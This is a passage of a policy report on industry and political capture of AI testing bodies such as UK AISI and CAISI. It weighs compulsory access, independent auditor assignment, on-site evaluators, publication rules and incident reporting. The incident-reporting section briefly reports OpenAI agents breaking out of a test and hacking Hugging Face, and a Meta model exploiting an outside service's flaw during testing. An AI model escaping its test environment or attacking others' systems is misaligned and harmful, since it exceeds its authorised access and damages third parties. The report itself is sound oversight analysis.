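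Meanwhile, control was moving to the White House. In October, Reuters, citing The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials there, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI six months earlier, around the time Burns lost the job. In November, according to ABC News, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

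A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department made it necessary to bring the body's leaders closer to where AI decisions are made. Supporters also think the move could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible. In June, Axios described rivalries between Cairncross and Bessent over AI policy, and a small unit without a permanent director could easily be ignored in such a contest.

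Closeness to political leaders does not necessarily silence testers either. The encyclopaedia entry *AI Security Institute* says that Leung, UK AISI's technology chief, also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute still publishes unwelcome findings. The American arrangement is more worrying because Cairncross, one of the officials in charge, was reportedly among those who told CAISI to pause its public reports, and his office reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the British testers.

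Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House might alter or mute findings out of deference to the technology industry, which would be capture through political control. One possible channel is Trump's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which he has asked for a report on AI's risks. His appointees to the council include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. But nobody has published evidence that a company asked for the pause in CAISI's reports. Even if American developers benefited from the pause, that would not show that they caused it.

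### What researchers say about industry influence

Published research on capture mostly concerns AI policy in general rather than the testing bodies. Wei, who was a fellow at the RAND research organisation, and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with experts in government, research and advocacy. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The table shows the channels of influence that interviewees most often considered important.

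| Channel of industry influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for instance by choosing which risks to discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Managing information, usually by withholding it | 9 |
| Deference to the status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most interviewees nonetheless did not think the industry had captured American AI policy. Those who worried about the future mostly feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors. The interviews took place before the US institute signed its first access agreements, so they cannot show how it behaved afterwards. A developer can shape a test without asking for a favourable result, by withholding information or choosing how to measure safety, and the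 interviews suggest looking for both.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reached a much harsher conclusion. It identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases that fitted them in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The most common patterns involved arguments that regulation is unnecessary or harms innovation, and companies evading or disputing existing law. This is good evidence that companies try to influence governments in many ways. It is weaker evidence that they succeed, because a company can argue against a rule and lose, and because the articles covered events where reporters would expect to find lobbying.

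*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that relying on a few companies' goodwill exposes independent evaluation to "industry and ideological capture". Ideological capture could also affect government testers. If most of them share the developers' assumptions about which risks matter, they may neglect other risks even if no one asks them to.

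### Industry capture and political control

On the public evidence, industry capture of UK AISI is possible but unlikely to be extensive. The institute has strong reasons to please developers, yet it has published findings that hurt the two developers it works with most closely. Private records could change this judgement, especially if they showed that the institute had softened reports on Google's models or dropped a test after a developer complained.

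The lack of proof of industry capture is less reassuring for CAISI, because outsiders can see little of its work on American models. The visible evidence suggests that the administration steers CAISI for its own reasons, sometimes against a developer's wishes.

The evidence of political control over the American body is much stronger. Officials reportedly stopped its public reports, removed a director because of a past employer and took over supervising senior staff. Much of this comes from unnamed sources, but several news organisations reported parts of it, and the changes of director are on the record. British ministers could exert similar control, since they created UK AISI without a statute and changed its remit themselves, but no minister is publicly known to have blocked one of its findings.

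## Which rules would favour disclosure over capture?

UK AISI has to ask developers for their models, and officials can stop CAISSI from publishing what it learns. New rules could change either situation. The model of repeated rounds helps to compare the proposals, because each one changes the probability of detection, the losses from disclosure, the value of the relationship, or how easily testers and developers can collude.

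### Powers to compel access

The most direct proposal is to give testers a legal right to access models. On 13 July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to open their models for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when it found harm. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the institute's argument that UK AISI has excellent technical staff but no connection to anyone who can act on its findings.

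Two parliamentary committees then asked for legislation. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an AI bill and a new regulator, mainly to protect people from discrimination, loss of privacy and similar harms. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) dealt with testing more directly. The ten gaps it listed in Britain's rules included the lack of statutory powers to access models, of independent checks on developers' safety claims, and of any power to halt a release.

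Ministers have become less receptive to legislation. In July Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended voluntary testing but told MPs that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he objected mainly because Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it regulated alone.

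This fear has some basis. In 2024 Meta withheld a version of its Llama models from the European Union and blamed unpredictable regulation. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a developer would give up less by leaving it. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept selling their models in the EU. Voluntary access isn't secure either, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, because UK AISI lost it for 17 days in autumn 2026. Researchers had warned MPs in July that Britain could not rely on continued access to the most advanced systems (Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026)).

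A British law would probably not have settled the autumn dispute. The developers would have had to choose between a British demand and a White House request, and only the US government had shown that it could take a model off the market worldwide.

The EU already has powers of this kind. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and obtain access to source code. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate category.

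These powers were four months old in December 2026, so there is little record to judge them by. They apply to models on the European market and do not give the Commission a general right to test a model before release. A developer that first gives testers access the day after launch can therefore comply with the Act, even though the testers may be too late to prevent harm.

Compulsion mainly changes what a developer loses if the testers catch it hiding something. Under a voluntary agreement, it can lose only the relationship. In an earlier example, that relationship was worth 8.1 rounds of benefits from the next round onwards, so the developer would hide a fact that cost 10 to disclose, even if detection was certain. A fine can exceed the value of the relationship, and it still deters in the last round. If the detection probability is 0.5, a fine above 20 would make disclosing that fact cheaper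 on average than hiding it.

The European fine may be too small to make developers disclose the facts that would lose them the most money. Three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue. If the chance of detection is 50 per cent, the expected fine is at most five or six days' revenue, so a developer that would lose more than that by admitting a fault would do better to hide it. The power to withdraw a model is a stronger threat, though the Commission may hesitate to use it against a product that millions of Europeans rely on.

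A law would also have to define what developers must hand over. As eWeek notes, testing the base model alone is different from testing an agent with tools, credentials and network access. The obvious definition, the model as sold, would leave out the helpful-only versions that UK AISI uses to measure dangerous abilities. A law that used this definition could give testers less of this kind of access than some developers already provide voluntarily.

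### Would compulsion make developers less candid?

Opponents of compulsion worry that developers would hand over only what the law demands. In 2025 OpenAI's engineers met UK AISI about once a week and discussed half-finished safeguards. They might say much less if a regulator could use their remarks to order a recall.

Evidence from other industries mostly favours compulsion, at least for information that someone can check. Banks reported more overdue loans when tougher examiners were in charge, and American factories volunteered violations to an environmental agency that could inspect and fine them. However, loan records and spills leave traces, so neither example shows whether an engineer would still mention a vague suspicion to an official with legal powers. AI testers also can't demand to hear a suspicion they don't know exists.

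Britain could reduce this risk by giving the powers to a separate regulator and leaving the technical conversations to UK AISI. The two bodies would need a published rule on what UK AISI must pass on to the regulator. Without one, a cautious developer would assume that UK AISI passed on everything. The rule could promise a lower penalty for problems that a developer reports itself, provided the regulator had a reasonable chance of discovering unreported ones.

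### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Legal access does not make a tester independent. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this problem in a randomised trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat, India ("Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms", 2013).

Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year. Normally a factory chooses its own auditor and pays the bill, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a client. The trial covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers left this system in place for about half of them and changed four things for the other 233:

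- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the readings soon after the audits.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

The old system produced almost worthless reports. Auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the legal limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution, while the independent engineers found that 59% did. A suspicious number of reported readings were just below the limit.

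The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit. Some auditors worked under both systems during the trial and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from finding better people. The factories also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

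The Gujarat trial is the best evidence for any of the proposals, because random assignment rules out the usual explanation that honest companies choose honest auditors. However, it tested the changes as a package, so its results don't reliably show how much each contributed. The law also required the audits, and the regulator could close factories. If factories could have declined the audit, many of those over the limit presumably would have.

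The reform worked by making collusion harder. Suppose an auditor earns a profit of 1 a year from a factory and has a discount factor of 0.9. Losing the factory's business after an honest report costs the auditor 9 in future profits, so the factory can put pressure on the auditor without offering a bribe or saying anything. When somebody else assigns next year's auditor, the factory can no longer promise the business or threaten to take it away.

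A related problem arises when Western brands commission audits of working conditions at the factories that supply them. In "Monitoring Global Supply Chains" (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed 16,795 such audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Auditors reported fewer violations when one of them had audited the factory before or when the factory paid for the audit. They reported more when they had more experience and training.

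A factory might have improved between visits, but a new auditor should have noticed that too. The bigger difficulty is that nobody repeated these audits, so the researchers counted reported violations without knowing the true number. A returning auditor may have ignored trivial faults that a newcomer wrote down. Even so, the result agrees with the study of FDA device inspections, in which an inspector's findings predicted recalls less well the more often that inspector had visited the plant.

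The two results on experience suggest that AI testers should know the work well without being too familiar with the particular company. This is hard to achieve because very few people have enough experience with frontier models to do the testing well.

### The clearinghouse and the auditor pledge

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system similar to Gujarat's for American AI developers. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors against minimum standards, supervise them and assign them to companies. Developers would pay fees into the scheme, so auditors would not depend on a particular client for income.

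In December 2026, six companies accepted dates for the commitments they had made in the September accord. According to Stan, they agreed these with the White House's AI task force:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
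| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The companies set no date by which the auditors must finish. The companies must hire the auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due, so an auditor may start work without a standard to audit against. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding".

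The next table compares the two plans with the Gujarat trial.

| Question | Gujarat trial | Clearinghouse proposal | Auditor pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | Researchers, at random | The clearinghouse | The company |
| Who pays? | A central fund | Industry fees | The company |
| Who checks the auditor? | Engineers who repeat the readings | The clearinghouse | Nobody named in the commitments |
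| Can the company decline? | No | Yes | Yes |

On the first two questions, the pledge repeats the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. An AI company also has more to offer an auditor than a factory does, because there are so few frontier developers that an auditor who lost one as a client could lose a large part of its market. The pledge may still do some good, since an outside auditor can read internal records that government testers never see, and an honest one might persuade managers to fix a control that does not work. But the public would learn little from a favourable report produced under this arrangement.

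The clearinghouse proposal solves this problem better, but its fees are optional, so a developer that expects a bad audit can stay out. If enough developers joined, outsiders might become suspicious of those that did not, much as in unravelling, but a company with popular models might easily survive the suspicion. Congress could make audits compulsory, or federal agencies could buy only from developers that take part. The second option would raise the value of the relationship without requiring a new regulator.

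Optional fees could also give developers influence over the clearinghouse. The drug industry bargains with the FDA over fees every five years, whereas AI companies could threaten to leave at any time. The proposal's advocates argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies and that private auditors could partly make up for this. That is a good reason to keep politicians from controlling testing, but a clearinghouse under federal oversight would still be exposed to their influence.

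Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a British version in which UK AISI would help set requirements and the UK Accreditation Service would certify private firms that meet them. This could increase the supply of competent testers, but certification alone would not make them more honest, because an auditor that the developer picks and pays has the same reason to please its client whether or not it is certified.

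### Evaluators inside the companies

In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would place evaluators inside frontier developers' laboratories, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training.

Evaluators working at a developer's offices would see much that remote testers do not. They could watch how staff use a model before its release, hear about a test that went badly, or ask why someone had dropped a safeguard. In the main example, raising the probability of detecting such facts from 0.1 to 0.5 would raise the highest cost at which honesty is the better choice from 0.76 to 2.37. On-site access would probably improve detection of internal arguments and memos more than any other proposal.

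Teams of examiners assigned to large banks had full legal access, but some became anxious about upsetting the people they met every day. Evaluators at an AI laboratory could face the same pressure, because they would eat lunch with engineers whose work they probably admire and whose salaries they might want. This close contact would make problems easier to detect, but it would also make collusion easier.

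Nuclear power provides another precedent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. The operator has to give them an office and the same access to the plant as regular employees. Inspectors may stay at one plant for no more than seven years, which gives them time to learn how it works but eventually ends their relationship with the operator.

Their presence did not prevent a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers discovered that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a lining roughly a centimetre thick. The plant's operator had given the regulator false information about its inspections of the lid, and agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million. The regulator's inspector general also found that staff had let the plant keep running past a proposed shutdown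 date, largely to spare its owner the cost.

Davis-Besse shows that a company can deceive inspectors who work on its own site, and that the inspectors' superiors can be lenient for their own reasons. Evaluators inside AI companies would therefore need a way to report problems that does not pass through a single manager, and someone outside the laboratory should periodically check their work. Davis-Besse is one failure in a programme that covers dozens of plants, so it does not show that resident inspectors are useless.

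Amodei's proposal is much stronger than an invitation because it would be a legal requirement. If a developer could send the evaluators home, the evaluators would be in the same position as today's testers. But a requirement could favour the largest developers, as Stigler would have expected, if small companies had to pay for secure offices and staff to assist the evaluators. Limiting the rule to companies that train the most capable models would reduce that problem.

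### Public-interest groups as a third party

In "Tripartism" (1991), Ayres and Braithwaite argued that the conditions that help a regulator and a company cooperate also help them collude, which is the central difficulty of this subject. The usual remedies, such as rotating staff and limiting officials' discretion, make both cooperation and collusion harder. They proposed adding a third party that could see what the regulator and the company were doing while letting them continue to work closely.

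The third party would be a public-interest group, such as a trade union in the case of workplace safety. It would receive all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations with the company, and have the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to be able to compete for its place, because otherwise the company would have a reason to capture the group as well.

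This would make it harder for testers to forgive a developer they had caught hiding something, because a group that knew about the offence could object publicly or take action itself. If testers went from carrying out their threat in one case out of five to always carrying it out, the limit in the main example would rise from 0.76 to 2.37.

A zealous group might treat every reported fault as a scandal, which would lead developers to stop reporting faults. Suppose a developer loses 1 by telling the testers about a fault, and 4 if the public finds out. With the limit on expected loss at 2.37, the developer will still tell the testers as long as the chance of a leak is below about 46%. That leaves a considerable margin for a responsible group, but very little for one that publishes most of what it hears.

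In AI, some of the information could also help attackers. Hurel and colleagues take these risks seriously but recommend that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation. A few members of a public-interest group could get security clearance and read test reports in a government building. It is less clear who should choose them. Many organisations that understand frontier models depend on donors or staff with ties to the industry, and ministers could pick a group that never complained. Letting a parliamentary committee appoint the group's members for fixed terms would be a reasonable start.

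Ayres and Braithwaite's argument is mainly theoretical, and nobody has tried their full scheme with an AI testing body, but a small version would be cheap. UK AISI could let two or three outsiders read every report alongside the draft the developer first saw, and publish a yearly statement on whether the changes were justified.

### Publication without a veto

A testing body could also promise in advance to publish a summary of every test after a fixed delay. The developer could correct errors and ask the testers to remove dangerous details, but it could not stop publication. This would make collusion harder, because the testers could no longer offer to withhold results in exchange for access.

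Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, sets a deadline for disclosure. It reports each flaw privately to the company responsible, which normally has 90 days to fix it, and then publishes the details whether or not the company has finished. In 2021 companies took 52 days on average to fix the flaws it reported, down from about 80 in 2018. Other changes may explain the improvement, but companies at least did not get slower under the deadlines.

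Project Zero mostly examines products that anyone can obtain, so an angry company cannot shut it out, but UK AISI has no such protection when it tests an unreleased model. Publication also gives developers more reason to withhold information from testers, since more of what they share will eventually reach customers and competitors. If half of all disclosed facts became public, the average cost of disclosure under the figures above would be 2.5, and the developer would keep quiet.

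The delay can make publication less harmful, because a jailbreak that the developer has already repaired is much less embarrassing than one that still works, and less useful to attackers. The rule would also be easier to defend if all testing bodies adopted it, because a developer could not avoid publication by moving to a more discreet tester. The FDA's release of its refusal letters shows that an agency can publish bad news about a named company, though the FDA has the advantage that drug companies need its approval to sell their drugs in the US.

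A fixed rule would also help protect testers from politicians. An official who wanted to suppress a finding would have to break a published schedule, and outsiders would notice the missing report. Readers cannot now tell whether a report is missing because of an official's order, a developer's objection or a shortage of staff.

### Rotating testers and testing twice

Rotating staff weakens personal loyalties and brings in people with no past judgements to defend. But it hampers AI testing, because newcomers have to learn how a developer's safeguards work and the most valuable attacks often come from long study. Rotation also doesn't make later jobs in industry any less attractive.

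A testing body could limit the loss of expertise by replacing only some of the team. For instance, the lead tester could change after every third model while the engineers who know the system stay on. The body could then compare what newcomers and veterans find on the same model. Over time, this would produce evidence that AI testing lacks about the effects of long relationships between testers and developers.

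Rotation, like any rule that applies only to testers, does not address conflicts of interest among more senior people. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds advanced research, much of it on AI. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah asked whether the government considered any conflict too serious to manage by having the person step aside from particular decisions.

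Having two bodies test the same model can raise the detection probability. In the earlier example of two independent testers, it rises from 50% to 75%, which would lift the limit on *c* from 2.37 to 2.87. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort's "Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior" (1999) also supports dividing the work, because capture is easier to prevent when each regulator holds only part of the information about a company and so cannot do it as large a favour.

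The gain depends on the testers being different. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software. Sharing tools saves money, but teams that use the same tools may miss the same faults. If the second body finds only one in ten of the faults that the first one misses, the combined detection probability is 55% and the limit rises only to 2.49. Two teams that run the same tests also take twice as much of the developer's time before launch.

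A second assessor could also check the testing standard, such as the NSA's threshold for covered models under Executive Order 14409. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to designate government-sponsored research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres' contracts restrict work for other clients, so they do not depend on developers' money. But the government funds them, so they are a better safeguard against capture by industry than against political control.

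### Reporting incidents

The rules above mostly concern planned tests. A duty to report incidents would cover what happens between them, such as a model escaping its test environment or someone stealing its weights. The duty would raise the detection probability only if a company that stayed silent had a reasonable chance of getting caught.

In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Commission without undue delay, and can be fined under the AI Act if they don't. A California law in force since January 2026 gives large frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is a small sum for such companies.

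Much depends on how the rules define an incident. The Californian law covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control, and models that deceive their developer in ways that show a greater risk of catastrophe. It probably would not have covered UK AISI's July 2026 incident, which happened in someone else's test and hurt nobody. A broader definition would bring in more warnings but could overwhelm officials with reports of harmless oddities.

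Britain has no general duty of this kind for AI developers. After OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Onwurah asked Narayan in the same letter whether existing reporting requirements were adequate. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) says the committee will compare the protections in the proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with the evidence it hears on incident reporting.

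The White House's AI task force made an announcement on incident reporting on 9 October 2026, but it cannot penalise developers for failing to report unless Congress passes a law. The accord it oversees with the companies is nonbinding, and none of the commitments that received deadlines in December concerns incidents. A developer that ignored a federal request to report could therefore expect no fine, only some political displeasure, which may matter a good deal to a company that sells to the government.

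Aviation shows how an incident reporting system can earn trust. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but many hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. From 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, collected the reports instead and removed the names. The FAA agreed not to use the reports for enforcement, except for accidents or crimes. It also agreed to waive penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

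An AI version of aviation's near-miss reporting could let developers and their staff report near misses to a body that neither licenses models nor bans them. This would make disclosure to the tester less risky, and the body could publish the lessons without the names. But anonymity would be hard to preserve. There are thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so an informed reader could often guess which one had the near miss.

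Companies disclosed several incidents in the summer of 2026 without a legal duty to do so. According to eWeek, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, and Meta reported on 6 August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service during a test. In both cases, the model had attacked a system that someone else owned, so the developer could not count on the incident staying secret.

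Usually only employees know about a purely internal incident, so protecting those who report one would raise the probability of detection where testers have the least access. California's law protects staff who report catastrophic risks, while the British committee lists insufficient protection for whistleblowers as a gap. Such protection would also make stationed evaluators and outside auditors more useful, since an employee who noticed a missing document could safely tell them to ask for it.
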